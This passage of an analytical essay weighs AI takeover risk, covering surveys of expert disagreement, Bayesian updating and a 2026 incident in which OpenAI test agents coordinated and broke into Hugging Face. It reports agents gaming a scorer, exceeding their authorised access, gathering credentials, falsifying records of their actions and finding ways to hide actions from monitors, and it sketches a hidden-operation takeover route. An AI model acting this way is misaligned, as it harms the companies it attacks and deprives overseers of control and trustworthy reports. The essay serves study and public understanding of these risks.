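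On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired these across speakers, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The contradictions over existential risk were mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about values or the current state of AI.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the survey of sceptical arguments, agree about what AI can do today, and both think extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun thinks people will manage the danger with countermeasures, as they have managed others. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that works like a spam filter, blocking manipulation by other AIs. Yampolskiy compares permanent control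 of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because, he argues, it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions across all the topics rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. This difference is too small to give much support to sceptics who think long arguments tend to fail. If every premise were required and each had a 90% chance of being true, it would lower the probability of the conclusion from about 56% to 54%.

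The method is limited because about three-quarters of the arguments left out at least one premise, which the models had to fill in, and because podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts. The study also doesn't measure how much each disagreement contributes to anyone's p(doom). Still, its results agree with the adversarial collaboration's on the main point, that people in this dispute mostly want the same outcome but expect different things to happen. If so, evidence about how AI systems behave could in principle bring them closer, though it would do little to resolve a dispute about values.

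### What an evening at Harvard changed

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments and questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came. Among the 89 who completed a survey before and after, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

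Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 went up and six went down. Newcomers moved the most:

| How much they already knew about the topic | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

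The experts' fall comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80% and the median could only move between their midpoints. People who had just heard Soares warn of extinction may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study.

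Soares raised the audience's mean estimate by about six percentage points, but it was already 34 points above the AI researchers' 2023 mean before he spoke. The later date and the instruction to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded explain some of that gap, and Kestin and Soares agree that self-selection probably does too. Familiarity with the topic doesn't seem to have been the reason, since newcomers arrived with about the same estimates as people who knew the arguments well.

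## What observed AI behaviour does to the estimates

Eight weeks of argument in 2023 barely changed the estimates of either the sceptics or the worriers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, which gave both sides something new to consider. Whether this should change anyone's estimate depends on how likely such an incident was even if people keep control of AI.

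### How far an observation should move a forecast

Imagine 1,000 possible futures, 50 of which contain an AI takeover this century, so the risk is 5%. Suppose an alarming event happens in 30 of those 50 futures (60%) and in 190 of the other 950 (20%). If we see the event, we are in one of those 220 futures, 30 of which contain a takeover, so the risk is now 30/220, or about 14%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

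new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if a takeover is coming, divided by its probability if no takeover is coming. Here it is 60% / 20% = 3. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is again about 14%. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate at 5%, however frightening the event was, and a ratio below 1 would lower it.

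An event that was likely even without a takeover can't have a high likelihood ratio. If it had an 80% chance in futures without a takeover, the ratio is at most 100% / 80% = 1.25, which raises a 5% estimate to only about 6%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called the break-in a natural result of what people already knew, that AI systems cheat on tests and have become very good at hacking. Someone who really expected the break-in has little reason to change their estimate, though someone who thought it far-fetched may have more.

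Similar incidents aren't independent evidence. If they were, three incidents with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise a 5% estimate of takeover to 59%. But if the first makes the others much less surprising, their ratios might be only 1.2 and 1.1, and the estimate would rise to 17%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, roughly a third of the exercises were accidentally impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

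Instead, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, pieced together what followed during six days at OpenAI. They were working for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it, so they divided up the work of fooling the scorer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

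According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but this did not improve their scores. Agents later also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Other disclosures followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. It blamed the intrusions on a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that, by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about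 unauthorised activity by its agents.

Several of these cases involved hacking tests, and some came to light because the July break-in had made people look. They show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but they have so much in common that multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence.

### What the incidents suggest about each step of a takeover

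The break-in is fairly strong evidence that training can produce an AI that pursues ends its developers never intended. No one could tell from theory alone which tendencies training would produce. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that training had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common as the run went on. Some agents also dropped their own exercises and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Someone using Carlsmith's premises might raise their probability that alignment is difficult.

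Still, the agents were after a test score. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this incident, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

Some commentators think even milder language gives the agents too much credit. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that talk of an AI civilisation and a conspiracy distracts from OpenAI's human failures. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks OpenAI benefits from presenting its models as having intentions,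 because this lets the company avoid responsibility.

They may be right about intentions, but a takeover doesn't require malice. Alexander thinks the break-in resembled, on a small scale, the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the entire world into them. Khlaaf's explanation also gives reason for concern, because if a leading developer neglects basic engineering, people are more likely to lose control of a stronger system, at least until developers improve their practices.

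The evidence on coordination is more surprising, because Krishnan had treated cooperation between rival AIs as speculative fiction for now. In July, agents with different exercises shared discoveries, and some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the rest. But most of the activity came from copies of one model, and they often got in each other's way. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. AI also served as a check on other AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

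The agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and kept going for days. That shows impressive hacking ability, but it is far from the ability to control the world, and it is little evidence of whether an AI could build weapons or hold on to power. Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures starts at $1 trillion of damage, and the damage here was far below that.

The record on noticing and responding to such behaviour is mixed. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 5 the company opened a security incident over a related failure, made repairs and resumed testing without understanding what the agents were doing. Its own alarm went off only on July 19, and it connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in publicly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before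 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it hadn't applied it to these tests. It also found that running a model with the instructions and software from its public product could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that is right, much of the danger came from the company not using safeguards it had. Even a low failure rate can produce many failures, though. At Anthropic's rate of three cases in 141,006 runs, ten million runs would produce about 210.

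Saying that people contained the attack would also overstate their role. Most of the agents stopped at once early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Any claim that failures get detected also has a selection problem, because we hear only about detected failures. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, calls it fortunate that the agents hit an outside company, because otherwise OpenAI's internal failures might never have become public.

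So a reader could reasonably become more worried about some steps and less worried about others. Suppose someone who accepts Carlsmith's 2021 figures raises alignment difficulty from 40% to 55% because of the cheating, and lowers disempowerment from 40% to 30% because defenders with AI coped. Their total rises from 5.1% to 5.3%. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), a post on the economics blog that Tyler Cowen co-writes, similarly calls the net effect indeterminate. It gives as a reason to worry more that the incident came sooner, and was more dramatic, than expected. Its reasons to worry less are that a supposedly inferior Chinese AI seems to have defended Hugging Face well, and that apparently nobody was harmed. The lack of harm is weak evidence, because early failures would probably be harmless even in a future that ends in a takeover.

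### The bullseye argument

One sceptical argument makes an incident like this look like good news. It compares AI development to shooting at two bullseyes, one for AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave us and another for AI that could conquer the planet. People worried about takeover point out that most possible AIs would miss the first. The sceptics answer that most would also miss the second, as all eight billion humans do, since none of us could defeat everyone else. The outcome then depends on which bullseye developers hit first.

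| | Doesn't want a takeover | Wants a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't succeed | a flawed tool | a warning shot |
| Could succeed | a friendly superpower | human extinction or enslavement |

An AI that wants a takeover but can't achieve one may try anyway and fail. People would then watch for similar plans, regulate AI and spend more on safety, which should make the next AI less able to take over and less likely to want to.

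An AI might act too early for several reasons. A rival with different goals could soon overtake it, or its developers could be about to rewrite its goals. It might also misjudge its chances, since nobody would have trained it to take over the world. And if its plan required experiments, somebody might notice them.

On this view, visible failures are common in futures that turn out well. Someone who expects them in 80% of futures without a takeover and 40% of futures with one has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and should lower a 5% estimate to about 2.6% after seeing one. Someone with a ratio of 3 would raise the same estimate to about 14%. Both calculations are correct, but the two people disagree about how common visible failures are on the way to a safe future.

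The July agents were trying to pass a test, which makes them closer to a flawed tool than to a "warning shot". The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI seeking a takeover would act too soon. But we can still use it to test the other half of the argument, that a visible failure makes people improve their safeguards.

### What people did after the break-in

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model responsible, paused one kind of training for models it intended to release, and began monitoring its more capable models' reasoning whenever they used tools in that kind of training or in tests. In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training again until October 1. Reuters reported the same month that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra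 because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The bullseye argument was partly right, because a failure far short of a disaster was enough to make OpenAI spend time and money on these measures. It is less clear whether the changes work. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

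Governments have done less. Members of Congress sent OpenAI questions and opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and no law enforces it. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, is binding and takes effect in January 2027. But it wasn't a response to the break-in, because New York had finalised it by April 2026, months earlier, according to Mondaq.

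Carlsmith hoped that warnings would frighten people into acting, while Soares doubted that governments would learn much from them. So far, OpenAI seems to have reacted more as Carlsmith hoped, and the US government more as Soares expected.

The bullseye argument needs people to act on the warning as well as receive it. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 20% without a warning and 10% after a warning that people act on, and that a warning comes first in 70% of futures. If people always act on it, the average risk is:

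70% × 10% + 30% × 20% = 13%

If people act on only half of the warnings, the estimate is 16.5%. OpenAI missed signs in May, which is a reason not to assume that people will always act.

### Would a more capable AI wait?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the events of July might have been the last clear warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) points out that agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all apparently small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden from them.

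She wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far AI has come, not giving a 50% probability. On the route she has in mind, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work, until governments and militaries depend on systems the agents control. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be capable of setting up the hidden operation. The rest of the route also depends on how much work and authority people hand over, and the July incident is much weaker evidence about that.

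A year without incidents is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous AI systems learn to wait. Suppose the chance of such a year is 80% if AI is safe, 20% if it is dangerous and careless, and 80% if it is dangerous and patient. A year without incidents then makes careless AI less likely, but it doesn't change the odds of patient AI relative to safe AI.

Defenders of the bullseye argument can reply that waiting is risky for an AI if a rival might overtake it. The July agents weaken that reply a little, because they pooled their efforts despite having different tasks. But they shared an obstacle, and AI systems with conflicting long-term goals might have much less reason to cooperate.

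Danaher's complaint about the treacherous turn applies here too, because no amount of good behaviour can refute a worry that treats good behaviour as a possible trick. It helps to have evidence that doesn't depend on what an AI chooses to reveal. Alexander describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Researchers happened to be trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and it showed the model planning to cover its tracks. If such tools work well enough, researchers could use them to tell a safe AI from one that is waiting to misbehave. But a Bloomberg analyst cited by the Greek news site Insider.gr says OpenAI's newest model may be less transparent than earlier ones.

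### Has AGI already arrived?

Some conditions that once sounded implausible have at least partly come true. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalls people saying that AI might be dangerous if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power and scale AI up a thousand times. Companies then did much of this by ordinary means. Krishnan's equation required AI that has its own goals, acts in the world and deceives people. The July agents acted in the world for days without human direction and falsified some records, though their goal came from the test they were taking.

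Timothy Gowers used to doubt that AI could want anything, and in January 2025 this was his main argument against the risk of extinction. He now says that the arguments he made until recently are ones people think of when they first consider the question, and that they have standard answers. He started writing about the risk before he knew some of the more disturbing details of the July incident.

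Whether AGI exists is still in dispute. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test of game-like puzzles that humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed. The best score in March had been below 1%. But the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus disputed that it is.

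Which of the two scores to use depends on whether the supporting software counts as part of the AI. Neither score shows that Astra can do most people's jobs, which stricter definitions of AGI require. Floridi, who denied that true AI was plausible, could still say that a machine can solve all the puzzles without understanding any of them.

Calling Astra AGI also shouldn't by itself change anyone's overall estimate. Anna, the imaginary sceptic, gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving and a takeover a 20% chance if it did, which is 1% overall. If she adopts a looser definition that includes Astra, AGI becomes certain, but she can't conclude that a takeover is now 20% likely, because her 20% was for the more capable AI she had in mind, which may still be years away. She has to estimate the chance of a takeover again, given that systems like Astra exist. Her new estimate should be higher than 1% only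 if what Astra can do, or how it behaves, gives her a reason to raise it.
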